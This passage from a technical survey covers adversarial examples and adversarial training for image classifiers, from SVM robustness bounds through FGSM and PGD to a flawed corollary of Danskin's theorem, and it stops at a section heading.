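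$$\text{test error} \;\le\; \gamma + c\|w\|_2 + \frac1n\sum_i\max(0,\,1-m_i).$$

It remains to show that $\gamma$ goes to zero. Xu and colleagues cut the input space into cubes of side $c/\sqrt d$, once for each label, so that any two points in the same cell are within distance $c$. As $n$ grows, the numbers of training and test points in each cell become nearly equal in proportion to $n$, and nearly every point finds a partner. With $T$ cells in all,

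$$P(\gamma\ge\lambda)\;\le\;\exp\!\big(-n\lambda^2/8+(T+1)\log 2\big).$$

For fixed $c$ this goes to zero. If $c$ shrinks slowly enough as $n$ grows, and the kernel is smooth and rich enough to approximate any continuous function, the error of the kernel machine converges to the lowest error that any classifier could achieve, a property called consistency. Earlier proofs of consistency relied on the complexity of the class of classifiers or on algorithmic stability.

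Xu and colleagues conclude that robustness is the reason why regularised support vector machines generalise well. The proof supports a much weaker claim, because of the number of cells. If the inputs fill the unit cube in $d$ dimensions, each side needs $\sqrt d/c$ cells, rounded up, and $T$ is twice the $d$th power of that. For $c=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.1$, the bound on the probability falls below 1, and so begins to carry information, at these sample sizes:

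| Dimension $d$ | Cells $T$ | Training examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 450 | 250,000 |
| 5 | 13 million | 7 billion |
| 10 | $2\times10^{15}$ | $10^{18}$ |

For the image classifier with 10,000 pixels and $\|w\|_2=1$, the term $c\|w\|_2$ alone makes the bound on the error trivial unless $c$ is below 1, which requires more than $10^{20{,}000}$ cells. The value of $c$ also shrinks slowly. Under one schedule that Xu and colleagues give as sufficient, it could fall to 0.1 in two dimensions only after about $10^{20}$ examples.

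They present it as an advantage that their bound for perturbed copies doesn't depend on how rich the class of classifiers is. That is correct when the test data are slightly perturbed training data. For independent draws, though, the bound depends on the number of cells, which raises the same difficulty. Data that occupy only a low-dimensional part of the input space, as natural images may well do, would need far fewer cells, but the argument would then depend as much on the shape of the data as on the robustness of the classifier.

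Algorithmic stability is a rival explanation that avoids the problem. A support vector machine with a squared penalty is algorithmically stable, and the stability bound in the previous section, 0.004 at 10,000 examples, falls as $1/n$ and does not depend on the dimension.

The best evidence for the robustness view comes from the failure of the kernel $k(x,x')$ that equals 1 if the two inputs are identical and 0 otherwise. Every pair of distinct inputs is $\sqrt2$ apart in feature space, however close they are in the input space, so withstanding small feature disturbances gives no protection against even the smallest input perturbation. A support vector machine with this kernel can fit its training data perfectly, but it gives every new input the same label, and Xu and colleagues put its test error at 50% however large the sample. Some local stability in the input space is clearly necessary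 for learning with kernels. But this doesn't show that local stability explains how well support vector machines do on the few thousand examples they usually get.

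## Adversarial examples and local stability as a training goal, 2013 to 2015

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that neural networks with high test accuracy can be unstable under small changes to their input. For every network and image they tried, they could construct a nearly identical image that the network misclassified, which they called an adversarial example. Kernel machines can learn only if small changes to an input have little effect on their score, and before this paper it was natural to assume that accurate neural networks were stable in the same way.

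### The search for the smallest perturbation

Szegedy and colleagues started from an image $x$ with pixel values between 0 and 1 and a wrong label $l$, and looked for the perturbation $\delta$ of smallest Euclidean length that makes the network output $l$. The condition on the output is hard to handle directly, so they replaced it with a loss term:

$$\min_\delta\; c\,\|\delta\|_2 + \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,l\big) \quad\text{subject to } x+\delta\in[0,1]^d.$$

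A larger $c$ puts more weight on keeping the perturbation small and less on producing the wrong label. They solved the problem for different values of $c$ with L-BFGS, a general-purpose gradient-based optimisation method, to look for the smallest perturbation that produced label $l$. Because the loss of a neural network is not convex, the search gives only an upper bound on the distance to the nearest image that the network labels $l$.

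For AlexNet, a classifier of photographs, the average adversarial distortion over 64 images was 0.0065 (the root-mean-square change per pixel), which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps. On MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, an average distortion of 0.058 reduced a small network's training accuracy from 100% to zero. By contrast, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but about half were still classified correctly.

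The perturbations also transferred between networks. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of the MNIST training set and perturbed test images to fool the first. The second misclassified 5.9% of them, compared with 2.4% under random noise of similar size. Enlarging the perturbations to a distortion of 0.1 raised these error rates to 43% and 2.7%. Adversarial examples were therefore not just a product of one training run. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might be extremely rare and yet lie close to almost every image, as rational numbers lie close to every real number.

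Szegedy and colleagues also calculated an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of each layer of AlexNet. The eight bounds lie between 2.75 and 11, and their product is about 790,000. A small product would have ruled out instability, but one this large only shows that instability is possible. They proposed penalising the layer bounds during training.

They also tried mixing a pool of adversarial examples into the training data and repeatedly replacing part of the pool with new ones. A small MNIST network trained this way had a test error below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a penalty on the weights alone and about 1.3% for dropout, which switches off random units during training. The improvement appeared only when they perturbed the outputs of each layer as well as the images. Each adversarial example required its own L-BFGS search, so larger experiments required too much computation.

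### The argument from linearity

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that adversarial examples can exist without rare pockets, because a linear function of many inputs, such as the 10,000-pixel classifier in the first section, is vulnerable to small perturbations. With $n$ weights of average size $m$, a perturbation of maximum norm $\varepsilon$ can change the score by $\varepsilon m n$, which grows in proportion to $n$.

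Deep networks are nonlinear, but their designers choose components that behave almost linearly because this makes the networks easier to train. The rectified linear unit, for example, leaves positive inputs unchanged and outputs zero for all others. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore expected a perturbation designed for a linear model to work on deep networks too.

Evidence from simple models supports Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation and shows that depth is not the cause of the problem. Their logistic regression model for telling 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% on perturbed ones. In earlier experiments by Szegedy and colleagues, an average distortion of 0.062 was enough to make a linear classifier with a weak penalty on its weights fail on every image, about the same as the 0.058 and 0.065 for two networks with hidden layers.

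High dimension isn't a sufficient explanation either, because the score on a clean image can also grow with the number of inputs. The distance to the decision boundary is $|f(x)|/\|w\|_1$, so a linear classifier is fragile if its clean scores are small compared with the sum of its absolute weights. The linearity argument doesn't explain why training should produce such weights.

Linearity may also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If only the direction of a perturbation matters, and different networks learn roughly the same linear function from similar data, then they should fail on the same examples in the same way. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this with adversarial examples for a maxout network (a deep network built from piecewise linear units). When a linear classifier also misclassified an example, it chose the same wrong label as the maxout network 84.6%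 of the time. A radial basis function network, whose units respond only to inputs near a stored centre, did so for 54.3% of the examples it misclassified. The linear classifier agreed more often, as predicted, but 54.3% is still far above chance for ten digits, so a shared linear component probably accounts for only part of the agreement.

### The fast gradient sign method

For a network, replacing the loss by its linear approximation at $x$ and maximising over the $\ell_\infty$ ball gives

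$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big).$$

This is the fast gradient sign method. It needs a single gradient, which takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$ on MNIST, it raised the error rate of a maxout network to 89.4%, and the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. A change of 0.25 per pixel is easy to see, but MNIST digits are almost purely black and white, so people can still read them. On CIFAR-10, which has small colour photographs in ten classes, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ gave an error rate of 87.15%.

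The method made it cheap to produce new adversarial examples at every training step. Goodfellow and colleagues minimised a mixture of the clean and perturbed losses,

$$\alpha\,\ell(f_\theta(x),y) + (1-\alpha)\,\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y),$$

with $\alpha = 0.5$, the only value they tried. For a maxout network with dropout, the MNIST test error fell from 0.94% to 0.84%, which is ten fewer mistakes on 10,000 images. They then enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer and chose the length of training by the error on perturbed validation images. Over five runs the average test error was 0.782%, while the same large network without adversarial training had an error of 1.14%. The error on adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, although the remaining mistakes were still confident, at 81.4% on average.

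Two control experiments replaced the adversarial perturbation with random noise of the same maximum size. The networks misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of the adversarial examples, so the noise gave almost no protection, as the calculation for linear scores predicts, because random changes mostly cancel. A penalty on the absolute values of the first layer's weights did not help either. A coefficient as small as 0.0025 left the training error above 5%, and smaller ones did not improve the test error. Goodfellow and colleagues explain this with the linear case, where adversarial training subtracts $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ from the score margin inside the loss. Once an example has a large margin, the subtraction hardly changes the loss, but an ordinary penalty still applies.

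One of their results suggests that the 17.9% error rate was too optimistic. Adversarial examples they had made for the original network produced an error rate of 19.6% on the new one, higher than examples made with the new network's own gradient. The gradient step therefore did not always find the worst perturbation in the ball. Researchers later traced much more serious failures to this gap between the single step and the true worst case.

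They also disagreed with the earlier work about where to perturb. In networks with unbounded hidden units, training against perturbations of the hidden layers produced very large activations, which made a fixed perturbation negligible. Perturbing only the image usually worked better. Kernel models with feature perturbations don't have this problem, because their feature map is fixed in advance.

### An uncertainty set around each example

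Goodfellow and colleagues noted that their procedure could be seen as minimising a worst-case error, and ended by calling for training methods that produce more locally stable models. *Understanding Adversarial Training* (Shaham, Yamada and Negahban, 2015) took up both points and derived the procedure from robust optimisation. Shaham and colleagues give each training example $x_i$ an uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}_i$ and minimise the total loss with every example at the worst point of its set. If the sets are norm balls, this is the adversarial training objective from the first section. They cite the equivalences for the Lasso and for support vector machines as precedents, but the support vector machine theorem doesn't carry over directly because it assumes a perturbation budget shared across examples.

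Solving the inner maximisation exactly is intractable for a neural network, and even an approximate solution at every update would be slow. The algorithm therefore takes one step on the inputs and one on the parameters. For each small batch of examples, it does the following:

1. Calculate the gradient $g_i = \nabla_x \ell(f_\theta(x_i),y_i)$ for every example, with the parameters fixed.
2. Move each example to $\tilde x_i = x_i+\delta_i$, where $\delta_i$ maximises the linear approximation $g_i\cdot\delta$ over all perturbations that stay inside $\mathcal{U}_i$.
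3. Take one gradient descent step on $\theta$, using the loss at the perturbed examples.

The first and third steps each need a forward and a backward pass, so an update takes about twice as long as in normal training. The parameters are updated only on the perturbed examples.

For a ball of radius $r$, the dual-norm identity solves the second step. The largest increase in the linear approximation is $r\|g\|_*$, and the perturbations that achieve it are the steepest-ascent steps:

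| Ball | Steepest-ascent step | Example: $g=(3,-4)$, $r=0.1$ | Predicted rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | $r\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$ | $(0.1,\,-0.1)$ | 0.7 |
| $\ell_2$ | $r\,g/\|g\|_2$ | $(0.06,\,-0.08)$ | 0.5 |
| $\ell_1$ | $r$ on the entry of $g$ with the largest absolute value, with its sign | $(0,\,-0.1)$ | 0.4 |

The $\ell_\infty$ step changes every pixel by the same amount and is exactly the fast gradient sign method. The mixed loss of Goodfellow and colleagues also fits the framework if the training set contains every example twice, once with a ball as its uncertainty set and once with only the example itself. Weighting the two copies equally gives $\alpha = 0.5$.

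The connection with an older method is looser. Rifai, Dauphin and colleagues (2011), in *The Manifold Tangent Classifier*, assumed that the data lie near a smooth surface of low dimension, and trained a classifier to be insensitive to small movements along it. In the notation of Shaham and colleagues, the loss contains the penalty

$$\beta\sum_{u\in\mathcal{B}_x}\big(u\cdot\nabla_x o(x)\big)^2,$$

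where $o(x)$ is the network's output and $\mathcal{B}_x$ is a basis of the plane tangent to the surface at $x$. Suppose now that the uncertainty set contains only the points of the surface within Euclidean distance $r$ of $x$. For small $r$, the steepest-ascent step is the gradient of the loss, projected onto the tangent plane and rescaled to length $r$. The loss then rises by about $r$ times the length of the projected gradient.

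Both methods therefore discourage steep changes along the surface, though one penalises the squared gradient of the output and the other the unsquared gradient of the loss. The full ball also includes perturbations that leave the surface, and neither method protects against those.

### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Shaham and colleagues first trained a baseline network for each data set in the ordinary way. The MNIST network had two convolutional layers, and the CIFAR-10 network was a variant of VGG, a standard deep architecture. They attacked each baseline with single steps in all three norms, and kept perturbed test images that the baseline had classified correctly before the attack and misclassified after it. This gave 1,203 adversarial examples for MNIST, some with only one pixel changed, and 1,712 for CIFAR-10. They then retrained each network with their algorithm, once for each norm.

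| Training | MNIST, clean | MNIST, 1,203 adversarial | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, 1,712 adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 99.09% | 0% | 90.79% | 0% |
| $\ell_1$ | 99.16% | 33.83% | 91.11% | 56.31% |
| $\ell_2$ | 99.28% | 76.55% | 91.04% | 59.92% |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 99.33% | 79.96% | 91.36% | 65.01% |

They also used the fast gradient sign method to make new adversarial examples for each network from its own parameters. The retrained networks were more accurate under this attack than the baselines at a range of $\varepsilon$ values. On CIFAR-10, the retrained networks took about as many passes through the training data to converge as the baselines did.

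The accuracies on the fixed adversarial examples are hard to interpret because the baseline's 0% follows from how Shaham and colleagues selected the images. Any other network would probably get some of them right, but the experiment didn't include a second network with ordinary training to show how many. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015) report a large effect of this kind in *Learning with a Strong Adversary*. Their CIFAR-10 network with dropout and no adversarial training classified 77.4% of a fixed adversarial set correctly, because the set was made against a different network. When they attacked the dropout network itself with the same method, its accuracy was 48.0%.

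The new attacks avoid this problem, but they take only a single step, similar to those used in training. A stronger search might have found perturbations of the same size that still fooled the retrained networks. The derivation doesn't rule this out, because it shows what the algorithm is meant to minimise but doesn't bound the stability of the result. It also relies on a linear approximation over the whole radius, and Shaham and colleagues report neither the training radius nor any check of that approximation. Stronger tests came with multi-step training from 2017.

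Clean accuracy rose in all six retrained networks, by up to 0.24 percentage points on MNIST and 0.57 on CIFAR-10. Shaham and colleagues had expected this because they assumed that many test points lie close to training points of the same class, an idea also behind the generalisation proof for support vector machines. They did not repeat the training runs, so the smaller gains may be due to chance. Later work with stronger adversaries did not generally find an increase.

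### Two parallel proposals

Huang and colleagues independently proposed the same min-max objective. They looked for a stronger attack by calculating, for each wrong label, how far a linear approximation of the network's output probabilities places the input from that label, and moving towards the nearest one. This costs as many times more than a loss gradient as there are classes, so for training they used an $\ell_2$ step along the gradient instead. They trained only on perturbed examples, as Shaham and colleagues did, and compared the result with the mixed loss:

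| Training, no batch normalisation | MNIST, clean | MNIST, attacked | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout only | 99.2% | 48.9% | 88.1% | 46.6% |
| Mixed loss | 99.4% | 90.4% | 85.6% | 73.4% |
| Perturbed examples only | 99.3% | 96.3% | 86.4% | 75.0% |

This table uses the stronger attack, with perturbations of Euclidean length 1.5 on MNIST and 0.5 on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, both forms of adversarial training reduced clean accuracy relative to dropout alone, so even in 2015 the increase was not a general result.

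Huang and colleagues also found that batch normalisation, which rescales the activations inside a network, raised the accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network under attack from 41.0% to 73.8%, almost as high as the 75.0% from adversarial training. Batch normalisation may have made the network that much more stable, or it may have made the attack's linear approximation less accurate. Results from an attack based on one gradient can't show which explanation is right.

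The second proposal dispensed with labels. In *virtual adversarial training*, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, added a penalty to the ordinary loss,

$$\lambda\,\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\,|\,x)\,\big\|\,p(\cdot\,|\,x+\delta)\big).$$

Here $p(\cdot\,|\,x)$ is the network's distribution over labels, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}$ measures how much two distributions differ. The penalty pushes predictions near $x$ towards the prediction at $x$, whether or not the prediction at $x$ is correct.

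The divergence has its minimum, zero, at $\delta=0$, so its gradient there is also zero and gives no direction for an attack. Miyato and colleagues therefore use the second-order approximation $\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. The best perturbation points along the eigenvector of $H$ with the largest eigenvalue. They approximate this perturbation by starting from a random direction $v$, calculating $Hv$ from a gradient taken a short distance from $x$, and rescaling the result to length $\varepsilon$. One round was enough in their experiments, and an update takes at most three forward and backward passes.

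For logistic regression, the penalty is approximately $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,p(1-p)\,\varepsilon^2\|w\|_2^2$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of one label. Bishop derived a penalty of the same form from random noise, but a random perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ has on average only $1/d$ of the effect, where $d$ is the input dimension (784 on MNIST).

Miyato and colleagues measured clean test error, not accuracy under attack. On MNIST it was 1.11% with ordinary training, 0.843% with random perturbations, 0.708% with adversarial training in the $\ell_2$ norm and 0.637% with virtual adversarial training. Random perturbations, with their size tuned separately, achieved more than half of the total improvement, although they had given almost no protection against the fast gradient sign method. The larger benefit came from unlabelled data. With labels for only 100 training images and the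 penalty also applied to the unlabelled images, the error was 2.33%, compared with 21.98% for ordinary training on the labelled images alone.

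## The saddle-point formulation and whether its gradient steps are sound, from 2017

A single-step attack finds a perturbation that raises the loss, but it doesn't show how much higher the loss could go within the same distance, so accuracy measured under such attacks can be misleading. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) gave an example in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Shaham and colleagues had reported 70% accuracy under single-step attacks with $\varepsilon = 0.7$. But an adversary who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey, which no classifier can label correctly except by luck.

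Mądry and colleagues write $\rho(\theta)$ for the adversarial risk and $\mathcal{S}$ for the set of allowed perturbations. They call minimising $\rho(\theta)$ a saddle-point problem and use it both to define security and to train models. The definition covers every attack within $\mathcal{S}$, including those not yet invented. With cross-entropy loss, a misclassified input has a predicted probability of at most 1/2 for its correct label, so its loss is at least $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. If $\rho(\theta) = 0.069$, then at most 10% of inputs can have an allowed perturbation that causes an error.

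This guarantee requires the true inner maximum, so most of the paper's evidence concerns how close a search can get to it.

### Projected gradient descent

The attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats the fast gradient sign step with a smaller step size $\alpha$:

$$\delta^{t+1} = \Pi_{\mathcal{S}}\Big(\delta^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta^t),\,y)\big)\Big).$$

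The projection $\Pi_{\mathcal{S}}$ maps the perturbation to the nearest point of the allowed set. For the $\ell_\infty$ norm, it clips each pixel's change to between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used $\varepsilon = 8$ and $\alpha = 2$ on the 255-step brightness scale. A pixel with brightness 100 might start at 103, move to 105 and then 107, and stop at 108 because 109 is outside the range. If the gradient changes sign, the next step moves the pixel back, and a single-step attack can't make this correction.

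Each run starts from a random point in $\mathcal{S}$. During training, the attack runs for a fixed number of steps on each batch, and then one gradient step updates the parameters using the loss at the final perturbations. With seven attack steps, an update needs eight forward and backward passes instead of one.

### Many starting points, similar losses

The loss is not concave in $\delta$, so different starting points can lead to different local maxima. If the losses at these maxima varied widely, one run would be poor evidence about the worst case. Mądry and colleagues tested this by running PGD from $10^5$ random starting points around each of a few MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images, continuing each run until the loss levelled off. For each image, the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. This was true of both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, though the losses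 were much lower for the adversarially trained ones.

The runs ended at different perturbations, which were about as far apart as random points in the ball would be, with angles close to 90° between them. On the line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point.

From this clustering of losses, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients will find much higher losses than PGD does, so a network robust to PGD is robust to all such attacks. They acknowledge that the experiment can't rule out isolated maxima with much higher loss. A network whose gradients carry no useful information would also show tightly clustered losses, because every run would fail in the same way. Clustering is therefore good evidence only if other kinds of attack also fail to find much higher losses.

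Small differences in loss can also matter near the decision boundary. The MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained was 93.2% accurate against a single attack run of 40 steps. Its accuracy fell to 90.4% with 20 restarts, and to 89.3% with 20 restarts of 100 steps each.

### Network size and the first results

A simple boundary that separates the training points may still cut through the boxes around them, so a robust classifier may need a more complicated boundary. Mądry and colleagues tried MNIST networks of increasing size, starting with convolutional layers of two and four filters. The smallest networks gave every image the same label when trained against PGD, although ordinary training produced accurate classifiers of that size. Larger networks reached a lower worst-case loss.

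On CIFAR-10 they compared a standard residual network with a version ten times as wide, at $\varepsilon = 8/255$:

| Network and training | Clean | Single-step attack | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, ordinary | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Standard, single-step | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| Standard, PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| Wide, ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Wide, single-step | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
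| Wide, PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

Networks trained on single-step perturbations failed completely against PGD at this radius. They were more accurate on single-step perturbations than on clean images, because the perturbations had become a recognisable pattern that revealed the label. Widening the PGD-trained network raised its accuracy by 7.9 points on clean images and by 2.1 points under attack.

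The MNIST network did much better, with 98.8% clean accuracy and 89.3% under the strongest attack at $\varepsilon = 0.3$, partly because of the data set. Only 3 of the 32 filters in the network's first layer were active, each with a single non-zero weight, so the layer computed $\max(0, \alpha x - \beta)$ for each pixel $x$, with constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Such a filter outputs zero for any pixel below $\beta$, so perturbing a pixel darker than $\beta - \varepsilon$ has no effect on it. This works well for digits that are almost purely black and white, but colour photographs have no comparable gap between dark and light. The network's accuracy dropped sharply just beyond the training radius of 0.3.

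### Later attacks and the present record

A gradient attack can fail because the network is stable, or because the defence makes the gradients useless, for example by rounding the input. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences presented at the same conference as the work of Mądry and colleagues, and found useless gradients in seven. They broke six of these completely and one partially. Where a component had no useful gradient, they ran it unchanged in the forward pass and replaced it with a smooth approximation in the backward pass. Adversarial training with PGD withstood their attacks, with accuracy close to what its inventors had reported.

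RobustBench, a public leaderboard, now tests defences with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that includes improved versions of PGD. At $\ell_\infty$ radius 8/255 on CIFAR-10, it lists the 2017 method's robust accuracy as 44.04%. In April 2026 the best entry had 73.71%, with 93.68% clean accuracy. Another entry reached 75.28% under AutoAttack by adding a filtering step to the same network after training, but an attack with a smooth backward approximation cut this to 73.10%, below the network's accuracy without the filter. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still gives the uncorrected 75.28% as the highest robust accuracy, and dates all 98 models on this leaderboard to 2018–2024.

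Most of the recent improvement has come from more data and larger networks. On RobustBench, a 2023 entry with 50 million synthetic training images reached 70.69%, and a modified architecture raised this to 71.07%. The current record belongs to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, who used 300 million synthetic images and more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. They still trained on ten-step PGD perturbations, but with a loss that balances clean and robust performance. To choose the network size $N$ and the number of images $D$, they trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters and fitted the loss to

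$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^a} + \frac{B}{D^b} + E,$$

where $B$ and $E$ depend on the quality of the synthetic images.

The fitted formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90% even with perfect synthetic images. In a small study, people also reached about 90% on the perturbed images, and Bartoldson and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to images that no longer fit their original labels. If so, the assumption that no allowed perturbation changes the correct label fails for roughly one image in ten at this radius. They estimate that matching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ operations, so the formula's prediction extrapolates across nine orders of magnitude. The human study is therefore better evidence for a ceiling below 100%.

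Training with less computation yields lower robust accuracy. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack for a fast method on a small network. In its comparison, only a multi-step method that used several times as much computation did better.

### Danskin's theorem

The parameter update treats the perturbation as fixed, although the worst perturbation changes with $\theta$. Mądry and colleagues justify this with a theorem that John Danskin published in the 1960s. For a single example, write $g(\theta,\delta) = \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)$ and let

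$$\phi(\theta) = \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} g(\theta,\delta)$$

be the worst-case loss. The theorem assumes that $\mathcal{S}$ is compact (closed and bounded, for a set of perturbations), that $g$ is continuous, that $g$ is differentiable in $\theta$ for every $\delta$, and that $\nabla_\theta g$ is continuous in $\theta$ and $\delta$ together. Let $\mathcal{S}^*(\theta)$ be the set of all perturbations that reach the maximum. Then the rate at which $\phi$ changes as $\theta$ moves in a direction $h$ is

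$$\phi'(\theta; h) = \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}^*(\theta)} h\cdot\nabla_\theta g(\theta,\delta).$$

For any maximiser $\delta$ at $\theta$, $\phi(\theta+th) \ge g(\theta+th,\delta)$, with equality at $t=0$, so $\phi$ rises at least as fast as the loss at $\delta$.

For the other direction, let $\delta_t$ be a maximiser at $\theta+th$. Then $\phi(\theta+th)-\phi(\theta) \le g(\theta+th,\delta_t)-g(\theta,\delta_t)$, and the right side is $t$ times $h\cdot\nabla_\theta g$ at some point between $\theta$ and $\theta+th$, with $\delta_t$ held fixed. By compactness and continuity, every limit point of $\delta_t$ as $t$ shrinks to zero is a maximiser at $\theta$. The rate is therefore at most the maximum in the formula.

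If the maximiser $\delta^*$ is unique, the formula reduces to $\nabla\phi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta g(\theta,\delta^*)$. A gradient step with the perturbation fixed at $\delta^*$ is then a gradient step on the worst-case loss.

### The corollary and a counterexample

Mądry and colleagues also stated a corollary for the case of several maximisers. They claimed that if $\bar\delta$ is any one of them and $v = \nabla_\theta g(\theta,\bar\delta)$ is nonzero, then $-v$ is a descent direction for $\phi$, meaning that a small enough step along it lowers the worst-case loss.

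The corollary is false. Its proof shows that $\phi$ rises in the direction $+v$, at a rate of at least $\|v\|_2^2$, and concludes that it falls in the direction $-v$. This is correct for differentiable functions, but a maximum of several functions can have a kink and rise in both directions, as $|\theta|$ does at zero. Danskin's formula actually gives

$$\phi'(\theta;-v) = -\min_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}^*(\theta)} v\cdot\nabla_\theta g(\theta,\delta),$$

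which is negative only if $v$ has a positive inner product with the gradient at every maximiser.

Take the loss $L = \theta_1 + 2\delta\theta_2$ with $\delta$ between $-1$ and $1$. The worst-case loss is $\phi(\theta) = \theta_1 + 2|\theta_2|$. At $\theta = (0,0)$, every $\delta$ gives the same loss, so every $\delta$ is a maximiser. Choose $\delta = 1$, where the gradient is $(1,2)$. A step of size $\eta$ along the negative gradient leads to $(-\eta,-2\eta)$, and the worst-case loss becomes

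$$-\eta + 2\cdot 2\eta = 3\eta.$$

The gradient step lowers the loss at $\delta=1$ to $-5\eta$, but the adversary can switch to $\delta=-1$. The worst-case loss therefore rises for every positive $\eta$, so a smaller learning rate doesn't help.

*Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and Dadi, 2023) identified the error. Cevher's lecture slides, *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, give a simpler counterexample. For $L = \theta\delta$ on the same interval, the worst-case loss is $|\theta|$, which is minimised at $\theta=0$, yet the gradient there at $\delta=1$ is not zero. The two-parameter example is more troubling because a descent direction exists and the gradient step misses it.

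### Combining the gradients, and whether it helps

To find the steepest descent direction, let $V$ be the set of gradients at all maximisers. The best direction of length at most one makes the largest inner product with any member of $V$ as small as possible. Exchanging the minimum and maximum, which is allowed after replacing $V$ with its convex hull (all weighted averages of its members), gives

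$$\min_{\|h\|_2\le1}\,\max_{v\in V} h\cdot v = -\min_{v\in\mathrm{conv}(V)}\|v\|_2.$$

The steepest descent direction is opposite to the shortest weighted average of the gradients. In the example, these averages run from $(1,-2)$ to $(1,2)$, and the shortest is $(1,0)$. A step of $\eta$ against it lowers the worst-case loss by $\eta$.

As a remedy, Latorre and colleagues propose Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), which approximates this direction from a finite number of adversarial examples. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes a version for text models, which looks for the best weighted combination of the examples' parameter gradients. On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues found that for networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation, DDi made robustness rise faster early in training and was more stable than PGD. PGD performed better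 for the more common networks with rectified linear units and batch normalisation, and they say that current theory can't explain why.

The error therefore invalidates a proof but seems to do little harm in practice. The counterexample suggests one reason, which is that a later step can correct a bad one. With $\eta = 0.1$, the first step moves $\theta$ to $(-0.1,-0.2)$ and raises the worst-case loss from 0 to 0.3. At that point $\delta=-1$ is the only maximiser and the gradient is $(1,-2)$, so the second step moves $\theta$ to $(-0.2,0)$, where the worst-case loss is $-0.2$. Two steps of size 0.1 against the combined gradient $(1,0)$ reach the same point.

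If the loss is convex in the parameters, a version of Danskin's theorem in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) shows that the gradient at any maximiser is a subgradient of $\phi$ (the slope of a plane that touches $\phi$ at $\theta$ and never lies above $\phi$). A small enough step against a subgradient brings the parameters closer to every minimiser, even if the loss temporarily rises. The loss of a neural network isn't convex in its parameters, so this result is only an analogy.

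Exact ties between maximisers are also rare at arbitrary parameter values, but training may well lead towards them. Reducing the loss at the worst perturbation tends to bring it level with the loss at the next worst, and the restart experiment found many distant perturbations with almost the same loss. When perturbations are nearly tied, the gradient is still correct, but it describes the change in worst-case loss only over steps too short to be useful.

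### When the search misses the worst perturbation

Even the correct theorem requires an exact maximiser, and PGD isn't guaranteed to find one. In seven steps of 2, for example, a pixel change that starts at $-8$ can't get past $+6$. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) shows that the wrong point can give a zero parameter gradient, which stops training. A simple case is $g(\theta,\delta) = \theta\delta^2$ with $\theta > 0$ and $\delta$ between $-1$ and $1$. The worst-case loss is $\theta$, with slope 1. But a search that starts at $\delta=0$ stays there because the gradient in $\delta$ is zero, and the parameter gradient $\delta^2$ is then zero too. A random start almost always avoids this particular failure.

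Mądry and colleagues reply that a local maximum is the true maximum over some smaller set around it, so the theorem applies to an adversary restricted to that set. This is correct, but a step that lowers the loss inside the smaller set can raise it elsewhere in $\mathcal{S}$. The single-step networks with 0% accuracy against PGD are an extreme example. The theorem also assumes a differentiable loss, but with rectified linear units the loss isn't differentiable on a set of measure zero. Mądry and colleagues argue that training won't hit those points in practice.

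The remaining support is mostly empirical. They observed that the adversarial loss fell steadily during training. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also concedes that Danskin's theorem doesn't strictly apply, but notes that the method gives good robustness against the kind of perturbation used in training.

### Alternating play with a linear classifier

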